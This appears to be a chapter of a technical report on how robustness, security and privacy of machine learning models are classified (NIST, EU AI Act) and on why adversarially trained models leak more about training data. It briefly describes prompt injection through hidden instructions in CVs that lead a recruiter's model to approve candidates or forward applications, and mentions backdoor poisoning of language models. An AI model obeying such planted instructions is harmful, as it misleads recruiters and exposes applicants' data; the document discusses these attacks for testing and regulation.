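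NIST's catalogue, by Vassilev and colleagues, instead groups attacks by the attacker's goal. For predictive models, such as classifiers, that goal may be to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. Evasion violates integrity, and membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data) compromises privacy. Data poisoning appears under both availability and integrity because an attacker can use it to make a model useless or to cause one particular error.

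For generative models, which include language models, the catalogue adds misuse as a fourth goal and lists prompt injection under all four. This overlap makes it harder to sort attacks into separate categories, but it helps testers plan. For example, a hidden instruction in a CV could make a recruiter's model approve a weak candidate, forward other people's applications or stop working. A tester who thinks of prompt injection only as a way to get wrong answers might not check whether the model forwards applications.

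The catalogue also lists model stealing as a compromise of privacy, because it uses "privacy" in the broad sense described in the first section. A company that assigns tests by the catalogue's headings could therefore leave model stealing untested if its privacy staff deal only with personal data.

Vassilev and colleagues say they take their concept of robustness from the Risk Management Framework, but they also describe robustness as the ability to withstand security and privacy attacks. By that description, a model that resists membership inference is more robust. This resistance has little to do with robustness as the framework defines it, because the model's answers are just as accurate whether or not someone can use them to identify a training record. A company that reports a "robustness" result to a customer therefore needs to state which test it ran.

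NIST planned to update the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, but the March 2025 edition still seems to be current. The May 2026 version of the catalogue's entry in the OECD's register of AI policies still describes that edition.

### Separate tests on the same model

Vassilev and colleagues recommend evaluating a new defence on several attributes at once, since improving one can make another worse. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' advice, because a tester can measure each property separately as long as every measurement uses the same version of the model. It is a problem if a company reports the accuracy of one version, the robustness of a second and the privacy of a third, because no customer can have all three in one model.

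In this invented example, a hospital is choosing among three defended versions of a diagnostic model. In the privacy test, an attacker guesses whether a patient's record was in the training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Version | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct guesses about training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 40% | 56% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 63% |
| C | 89% | 55% | 64% |

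The hospital can reject C, because B is better on every measure. Economists call A and B Pareto optimal because no other version on offer beats either of them on one measure without doing worse on another. The hospital can't choose between them from the figures alone. A hospital that accepts scans from outside might prefer B, because someone could have altered the scans. One that keeps the scanner and the model on an internal network might prefer A, which is more accurate and would also reveal less about patients to staff who queried it.

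Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that joint evaluation takes more resources and often shows no clear best option. It still gives the hospital more information than a robustness score alone, which would have ranked A last.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), an analysis of the Act's robustness rules, the Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels and applies most of its requirements to high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment. Providers of these systems must show that they meet the requirements before using the CE mark, the sign that a product complies with EU law.

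Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The article's fourth paragraph covers robustness and requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings. Backup systems are one suggested method. A system that keeps learning after release must also limit the risk that its own biased outputs will distort what it learns next.

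The fifth paragraph covers cybersecurity. The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against five things:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which is tampering with ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks
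- flaws in the model

Machine learning researchers would use "robustness" for resistance to several of these. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match the Act's robustness requirement to what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and much of its cybersecurity requirement to adversarial robustness.

Robustness and cybersecurity failures differ in whether someone meant to cause the error. The failure concerns robustness if the recruiter's model misreads a CV because of a smudge on the scan, but cybersecurity if it approves a candidate because of a hidden instruction. A similar distinction applies to training data. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which maps the Act's requirements to the risks they address, lists erroneous data under Article 10, on data governance, and model poisoning under Article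 15. A record may look the same whether a clerk mislabelled it by accident or an attacker did so deliberately, so a tester who finds a wrong label may not know which article it concerns.

Some cases are unclear even when the motive is known. Suppose a candidate copies whole sentences from the job advertisement into a CV after reading on a careers website that screening software scores such CVs higher. The candidate is trying to change the model's output, but has permission to submit a CV and has hidden nothing. The candidate could be considered an "unauthorised third party" exploiting a vulnerability, or the recruiter may just have an inaccurate model.

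The distinction has legal consequences because the standards differ. The system has to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but its defences against attackers only have to suit the circumstances and the risks. On a literal reading, a provider may have to do more about smudged scans than about hidden instructions. It seems unlikely that legislators intended this, and the first paragraph requires only an appropriate level of each, but the wording is open to dispute.

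Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant measures of performance, but it does not mention cybersecurity. Because the Act deals with adversarial examples under cybersecurity, it is unclear whether this provision covers benchmarks like RobustBench, which tests robustness to adversarial examples.

Writers on the Act also use its terms differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, describes robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. Under Nolte and colleagues' comparison, most of that would fall under cybersecurity. The disagreement is largely about words, since the provider has to deal with such attacks either way. But a provider that hires separate firms to test robustness and cybersecurity should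 check that at least one of them will test for these attacks.

### Stolen models and leaked records

Privacy is not one of the three qualities in Article 15. The article's closest reference to it is the phrase "confidentiality attacks", which the Act doesn't define. If the phrase has its usual meaning in security engineering, it covers both copying a model and extracting training records.

*Regulating AI Agents* reads Article 15 more narrowly, as concerning how a system behaves when someone interferes with it, not the theft of the model. The article's fifth paragraph gives this reading some support, because it begins with attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and copying a model through ordinary queries alters none of these. But extracting a training record does not alter them either, so a strict version of this reading would give the paragraph's mention of confidentiality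 attacks very little effect. The broader reading, which Nolte and colleagues' analysis favours, fits the paragraph's list of attacks better.

The Act addresses theft more clearly for the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that other companies build into their products. Article 55 requires their providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection, and an explanatory recital lists model theft as one of the threats. The recruiter's supplier might therefore have a clear duty to protect the underlying language model, but it remains uncertain whether the recruiter must protect its own customised version.

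Personal data have further protection. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* lists the leakage and misuse of sensitive information under Article 10, and the EU's general data protection law applies whether or not a system is high-risk. A provider could therefore pass every robustness test and still break the law if its model reveals an applicant's health record.

### Deadlines without thresholds

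The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws.

European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the Act's details. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. In November 2025, *Lost in Vagueness* reported that the standards' level of detail was still very uncertain and that the Act's provisions on robustness were not specific enough.

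*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a compliance checklist for companies. One question is which numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness, and similar questions cover the indicators and thresholds for cybersecurity. The company has to supply the numbers. Another question is whether the company could switch to new measures if the EU issued benchmarks.

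A single threshold for every system would be hard to defend. Suppose a model ignores 99% of hidden instructions. If 10,000 people apply for jobs and 1% of them hide an instruction in their CV, the recruiter can expect one undeserved approval, which an interviewer will probably notice. The same 1% failure rate would be alarming if a single hidden instruction could make the model email all 10,000 applications to a stranger. A useful standard would need to account for what the system can do after the model makes a mistake.

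### Where four failures belong

The table compares how four documents classify the same failures.

| Document | Adversarial example | Poisoned record | Stolen model | Leaked training record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Robustness and security, reviewed together | Robustness and security, reviewed together | Security, but outside the survey | Data privacy |
| NIST's framework | Secure and resilient | Secure and resilient | Secure and resilient | Secure and resilient, and privacy-enhanced |
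| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity | Integrity or availability, and sometimes privacy for generative models | Privacy | Privacy |
| EU AI Act | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, on the broader reading | Cybersecurity, with further rules on sensitive data |

Of the four failures, companies are most likely to overlook model stealing. It is a security problem in two of the documents and a privacy problem in another, and lawyers can dispute whether Article 15 covers it. Robustness tests also miss it (see the first section). Companies can reduce this risk by assigning each failure to a named team before deciding which heading to report it under.

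### What developers test

In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2024) examined the test code of 11 open-source projects on GitHub and sorted the tests by the property each one checked. The projects included computer vision, language, recommendation and application software.

The researchers found tests of 17 properties, but only 20% to 30% of them, or roughly three to five, came up often, including consistency, correctness and efficiency. They counted security and privacy as one property, which accounted for 2% of tests in computer vision, 0.9% in application platforms and 0.5% in language projects. Fairness tests were somewhat more common, at 6% in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision.

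Eleven projects are too few to represent the industry, and the study covers only tests stored with the code. A company that hires outsiders to attack its product once a year would appear to do no security testing. Because the study combines the two properties into one category, it also doesn't show which one developers neglect more. Even so, the low figures fit the surveys of developers described in the phishing section.

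Many of the tests came from ordinary software engineering. In negative testing, for example, a developer gives a program invalid input, such as a damaged image file, and checks that it reports an error instead of crashing. This is robustness in the traditional sense. Zhang and colleagues quote a standard engineering definition of robustness as working correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. But an adversarial image is a valid file, so a classifier can pass all its negative tests and still mislabel the image.

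Developers who use language models can also run ready-made test suites. TrustLLM, which Vassilev and colleagues list, covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It separates robustness from privacy but has no heading for security. A provider preparing for Article 15 would have to gather cybersecurity evidence from tests under other headings or from more specialised suites, such as AgentDojo for prompt injection.

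*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) describes a test suite based on the AI Act. Its designers took six ethical principles behind the Act, derived technical requirements from each and matched these with existing tests. The principle of technical robustness and safety covers "robustness and predictability" and resilience to cyberattacks, while users' privacy falls under a separate principle on data. The suite groups robustness and security together but tests each separately, a structure close to that of Article 15.

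Both suites mainly send a model prompts and score its replies, which works better for some of the failures in the table than for others. They can show that a model gives inconsistent answers or repeats a private email address, but they can't reveal a backdoor unless one of the prompts happens to contain its trigger. Their scores also don't measure how many queries an attacker would need to copy the model.

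## Why a more robust model can reveal more about its training data

In the previous section's invented hospital example, version B of the diagnostic model withstood attacks better than version A but revealed more about the patients in its training data. Researchers have measured the same pattern in real image classifiers.

### Guessing who was in the training data

Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a membership inference attacker as someone who already has a person's data and wants to know whether a particular dataset included that person. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone was in the training data reveals that they had the disease.

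The simplest attack uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the correct label. Training raises this probability for the training records, so it tends to be higher for them than for new records. The attacker chooses a threshold τ and guesses that a record was in the training data if

confidence in the correct label ≥ τ

Suppose 80% of a model's training records and 50% of similar new records score above the threshold. An attacker who checks equal numbers of each will be right about 80% of the training records and 50% of the new ones, or 65% overall, compared with 50% for random guessing.

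This works even if the model makes no mistakes. If the model assigns 99.9% confidence to one patient's diagnosis and 97% to another's, both diagnoses can be correct, and the difference still suggests which patient's data it was trained on. As with model stealing, the measure r stays at zero.

### Six defences and three sets of pictures

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compares ordinary classifiers with classifiers trained using six defences. Three were forms of adversarial training, including the method of Madry and colleagues. The other three were certified defences, which train the network to minimise a proven upper limit on its loss within the perturbation budget.

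The researchers used 1,900 photographs of 38 people (Yale Face), 60,000 small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. They applied a threshold to the model's confidence on the original pictures and on adversarially altered copies. For the certified defences, they also applied a threshold to the lowest confidence the proof allowed. The table gives the attacker's best result in each case.

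| Pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.85% | 68.83% | 76.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.12% | 64.49% | 52.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.43% | 75.67% | Not tested on the full set |

These are worst-case figures, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on each model's own data. A real attacker would have to estimate the threshold, for example by training similar models (shadow models) and seeing which one works on them.

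The gap in accuracy between training pictures and new ones explains only a small part of the leak. On CIFAR-10, the model from Madry and colleagues labelled 99.99% of its training pictures correctly and 87.25% of new ones. An attacker who guessed "training picture" whenever the label was right would be correct about 56% of the time. Guessing "training picture" whenever the model's confidence was above a threshold was correct 74.89% of the time on the same unaltered pictures.

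Song and colleagues conclude that all six defences increase the risk, but on Fashion-MNIST the certified models leaked less than the ordinary one. The researchers attribute this to the certified models fitting their training data poorly, with less than 90% accuracy even on the training pictures. When they trained a certified model on only a fifth of CIFAR-10, which it could fit, the attacker's accuracy was as high as 78.50%, compared with 71.50% for the ordinary model. A defence seems to increase leakage only if the network can fit its training data closely.

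### Why each record gains influence

Adversarial training trains a network to give the correct label to each training image and to any altered version of it within the perturbation budget. Each image therefore influences the model's behaviour over a larger region of inputs than in ordinary training.

This stability is much weaker on new pictures. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 model labelled 96.08% of its training pictures correctly but only 46.61% of new ones. An attacker could therefore alter a picture, check whether the model still labels it correctly, and guess from that alone whether the picture was in the training data. Based on these figures, the guess would be right about 75% of the time.

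To test the explanation, Song and colleagues removed 60 training pictures, ten at a time, and retrained the network each time. Removing a picture generally changed the robust model's confidence in it more than the ordinary model's.

They also varied the share of the training data they attacked. The threshold's accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 57.43% with none of the data attacked to 67.20% with half and 74.89% with all of it. It also rose with the perturbation budget, from 64.48% at 2/255 to 69.44% at 4/255 and 74.89% at 8/255. Ordinary overfitting may explain part of the increase, because the model's accuracy on new, unaltered pictures fell as the budget grew.

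### A better attack

Li, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* that confidence thresholds are a misleading measure of privacy. A threshold mostly identifies typical training images, which the model would label confidently even if it had never seen them. It tends to miss the unusual images, whose presence in the training data changes the model most.

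This weakness does not show up in overall accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of pictures in 100 classes, a confidence threshold correctly distinguished training pictures from new ones 75.62% of the time. When Li and colleagues set the threshold so that it misidentified only 0.1% of new pictures as training pictures, it found 0.08% of the real training pictures, no better than guessing.

They therefore used the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which compares the target model's confidence with that of shadow models. For each picture, half the shadow models have trained on it and half have not. The attacker fits a bell curve to the confidences in each group, after rescaling them, and calculates

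Λ = likelihood of the target's confidence if it trained on the picture / likelihood if it did not

A high Λ suggests that the picture was in the training data, even if the model isn't very confident about it. With the same limit on false alarms, LiRA found 25.71% of the training pictures.

Li and colleagues then trained 128 models with each of several methods and attacked ten models from each method. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs for a picture and an altered copy of it. AWP also disturbs the network's parameters during training, to find values that still work when changed slightly.

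| Training method | CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | CIFAR-10: training pictures found | CIFAR-100: accuracy under attack | CIFAR-100: training pictures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 8.20% | 0.0% | 34.17% |
| Madry and colleagues | 38.8% | 23.78% | 16.9% | 68.63% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.88% | 19.7% | 60.23% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.58% | 23.9% | 39.92% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 12.43% | 23.3% | 57.51% |

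The better attack confirms the main 2019 result, since every robust training method leaked more on average than ordinary training. The difference for AWP on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance, because its results varied a lot between models.

But more robust models did not always leak more. Madry and colleagues' method was the least robust of the four and leaked the most. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) overstates the link when it describes a broad trade-off in which leakage increases with robustness. Raising the perturbation budget within one method did tend to increase the leak, at least up to 8/255, but a method that becomes more robust by generalising better can leak less.

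How much a leak matters also depends on how rare members are among the people an attacker checks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that earlier tests often overstated LiRA's effectiveness, partly by assuming that half of the records were members. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. At the CIFAR-10 rates above, LiRA would wrongly label about 10 outsiders as members for either model. It would correctly label about 8 members for the ordinary model, so fewer than half of its positive results would be right. For the model trained with Madry and colleagues' method, it would correctly label about 24 members, and roughly 70% of its positive results would be right.

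### More data and better generalisation

Overfitting usually decreases as the training set grows. In *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, Hayes (2020) examined whether this removes the extra leakage from robust training. He measured what an attacker can exploit using the loss gap, which is the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records.

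Hayes first analysed a simple linear classifier for two classes. Every input value averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with standard deviation σ. For a perturbation budget ε smaller than μ, robust training produces a larger loss gap than ordinary training when the number of training records n satisfies

n > σ²/(2με) · ln((μ + ε)/(μ − ε))

With μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 1.1, so two records are enough. The loss gap approaches zero for both kinds of training as n grows.

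The result reverses at ε = 2μ, where robust training always has the smaller gap. But a change of that size turns an average member of one class into an average member of the other, so a classifier should give the changed example a different label, as Hayes acknowledges.

His experiments on CIFAR-10 used the more reasonable budget of 8/255. With 200 to 500 training images, too few for most practical classifiers, the robust models resisted membership inference better than the ordinary ones. As the training set grew, both kinds of model leaked less, but the ordinary models improved faster, so more data helps a robust model but may not close the gap.

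Improving generalisation without adding data can also reduce the leak. Song and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training that made the network treat original and altered pictures more similarly. On Yale Face, accuracy under attack rose from 77.63% to 88.52%, while the attacker's accuracy at membership inference fell from 68.83% to 63.14%. On Fashion-MNIST, the attacker's accuracy fell to 51.49%, which is almost chance, but the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell by about four percentage points.

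Broader research on membership inference supports the same conclusion. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends comparing any privacy defence with early stopping, which ends training before the model memorises more of its data. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that narrowing the gap between training and test performance consistently made attacks less successful.

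Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* that even models that don't overfit can leak information about a small subset of their training records. A model may need to memorise an unusual record to label similar ones correctly, so memorisation can improve generalisation. This may be why Li and colleagues, who compared methods of altering the training data, found only a weak correlation on CIFAR-10 (0.221) between the gap in accuracy and the success of LiRA. The correlation was 0.708 for an attack that used a confidence threshold.

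### Reconstructing faces

Another conflict arises when an attacker wants to learn what people in the training data look like. In model inversion, the attacker has a face-recognition model's parameters and searches for an image that the model classifies as a particular person. A successful search produces a likeness of someone in the training data.

In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested defences against this attack. Three were meant to reduce how much information the model keeps about its training pictures. These three protected faces roughly in proportion to how much they reduced the model's robustness. Each one-percentage-point cut in the attacker's success rate came with a loss of between 0.31 and 5.4 points of accuracy on adversarial examples, depending on the size of the perturbation.

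The researchers argue that a robust model relies on features people can see, so a picture constructed to fit the model looks like a face. A fragile model can rely on patterns that are useful for classification but meaningless to people. To test this, they reversed adversarial training to teach a network to use such patterns. A separate network could then identify the person in only 6.5% of the reconstructions, down from 84%.

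Memorisation did not explain these results. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a network could learn them only by memorising them, the reconstructions no longer resembled the real faces. Membership inference, however, detects memorised records, so a model can do well on one privacy test and badly on another.

### Differential privacy

A low score on a privacy test, as on a robustness test, may only mean that the attack was weak. Differential privacy offers a proof instead. It applies to the training program, which uses random numbers and so could produce many different models from the same data.

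Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible results of training. The training program A is differentially private with parameter ε_p if, for every such pair and every S,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε_p) · P[A(D′) ∈ S]

The parameter ε_p is unrelated to the perturbation budget ε, and a smaller ε_p gives more privacy. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) uses a common, looser version of the guarantee, in which a second parameter δ allows a small exception to the limit. The usual way to train a neural network under this guarantee is DP-SGD, which uses the capping and noise described in the section on poisoning.

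The inequality limits every membership inference attack, including future ones. Suppose an attacker knows all the other records and thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria's record was in the data. Seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most exp(ε_p). With ε_p = 0.5, the odds rise from even to at most about 1.65 to 1, so the attacker can be at most 62% sure that the record was there. With ε_p = 5, the limit is 99.3%, which offers Maria little protection.

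Differential privacy is a stability condition, like local robustness, but it concerns changes to the training dataset instead of changes to an input. If two datasets are close, training on either must produce any given model with nearly the same probability. This doesn't limit how the trained model responds to altered inputs, so a classifier trained with differential privacy may still label an image differently when someone alters a few pixels.

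### What the guarantee does against poisoning

An attacker who poisons k records changes D into a dataset that differs from it in k places. Call the original dataset D₀ and change one record at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ. Each step can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most exp(ε_p), so k steps give

P[A(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ exp(k · ε_p) · P[A(D₀) ∈ S]

Let S be the set of models that approve a certain fraudulent loan. Suppose training on clean data produces such a model 1% of the time, ε_p is 0.5, and a fraudster changes four records. Since exp(4 × 0.5) is about 7.39, the fraudster can raise that probability to at most about 7.4%, whatever they write in those records.

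*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) proves a related limit on how close an attacker who controls k training records can come to a chosen goal. The method needs randomness only during training, so the finished model can always give the same answer to the same input.

The protection weakens quickly because the limit grows exponentially with k. In the loan example, the limit with ten changed records is 148%, which rules out nothing. Even if the outcome had a one-in-a-billion chance under clean training, the limit would exceed 100% with 42 changed records.

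The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the language models described earlier are far beyond this. To keep the increase to the same factor of 7.39, a developer would need ε_p = 2/250, or 0.008, which would generally require much more noise. Khalil and colleagues warn that differential privacy often greatly reduces accuracy even in its usual role. The inequality is only an upper limit, though, so an attack may fail even when the proof no longer rules it out.

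### The same mathematics applied to pixels

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Lecuyer and colleagues introduced PixelDP, a defence against adversarial examples based on differential privacy. PixelDP treats a picture as the dataset and its pixels as the records. A layer of random noise inside the network limits how much pixel changes up to a chosen size can affect the probabilities of its outputs. The network processes the picture many times with fresh noise and chooses the label with the highest average score.

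The simplest version of the certificate, without δ, follows from the inequality above. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a permitted change can divide the winning label's average score by at most exp(ε_p) and multiply any other score by at most exp(ε_p). Here ε_p describes the network's sensitivity to pixels. No permitted change can alter the label if

winning score > exp(2ε_p) · highest other score

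Suppose "stop sign" has an average score of 0.80, the next label has 0.15, and ε_p is 0.5. An attacker can lower the first score only to 0.49 and raise the second only to 0.25, so the label stays the same. As with randomised smoothing, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the averages come from a sample.

Despite its name, PixelDP protects the label of a picture, not the privacy of the people in the training data. Song and colleagues found that membership inference was right 64.43% of the time against a PixelDP classifier for CIFAR-10 and 55.85% of the time against an ordinary one. To get both guarantees, a developer also has to limit the influence of training records on the model. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) proposes a method that combines them.

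### When robustness and privacy conflict

Robustness and privacy don't logically have to conflict. A classifier that gives every picture the same label with the same confidence never changes its answer and reveals nothing about its training data, but it is useless. Song and colleagues left open whether the two must conflict in useful models, and the later experiments haven't settled the question.

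In practice, robustness to altered inputs often conflicts with privacy. The conflict is most likely when a network fits its training data closely but its robustness carries over poorly to new data, and a larger perturbation budget tends to make it worse. Better generalisation can improve both robustness and membership privacy, though the face-recognition results suggest that it may not prevent reconstruction of training data.

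Limiting each training record's influence helps with both privacy and robustness to altered training data. Zhang and colleagues define robustness to include resistance to disturbances in both inputs and training data, so a single statement about how "robustness" affects privacy will be wrong for one of the two kinds.

Privacy should be listed separately from robustness, because a robustness score doesn't measure whether a model leaks its training data. A developer who adds adversarial training needs to repeat the privacy test on the new model and protect that test from attackers. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) reports that small changes to a picture can make a membership test wrongly identify it as training data.
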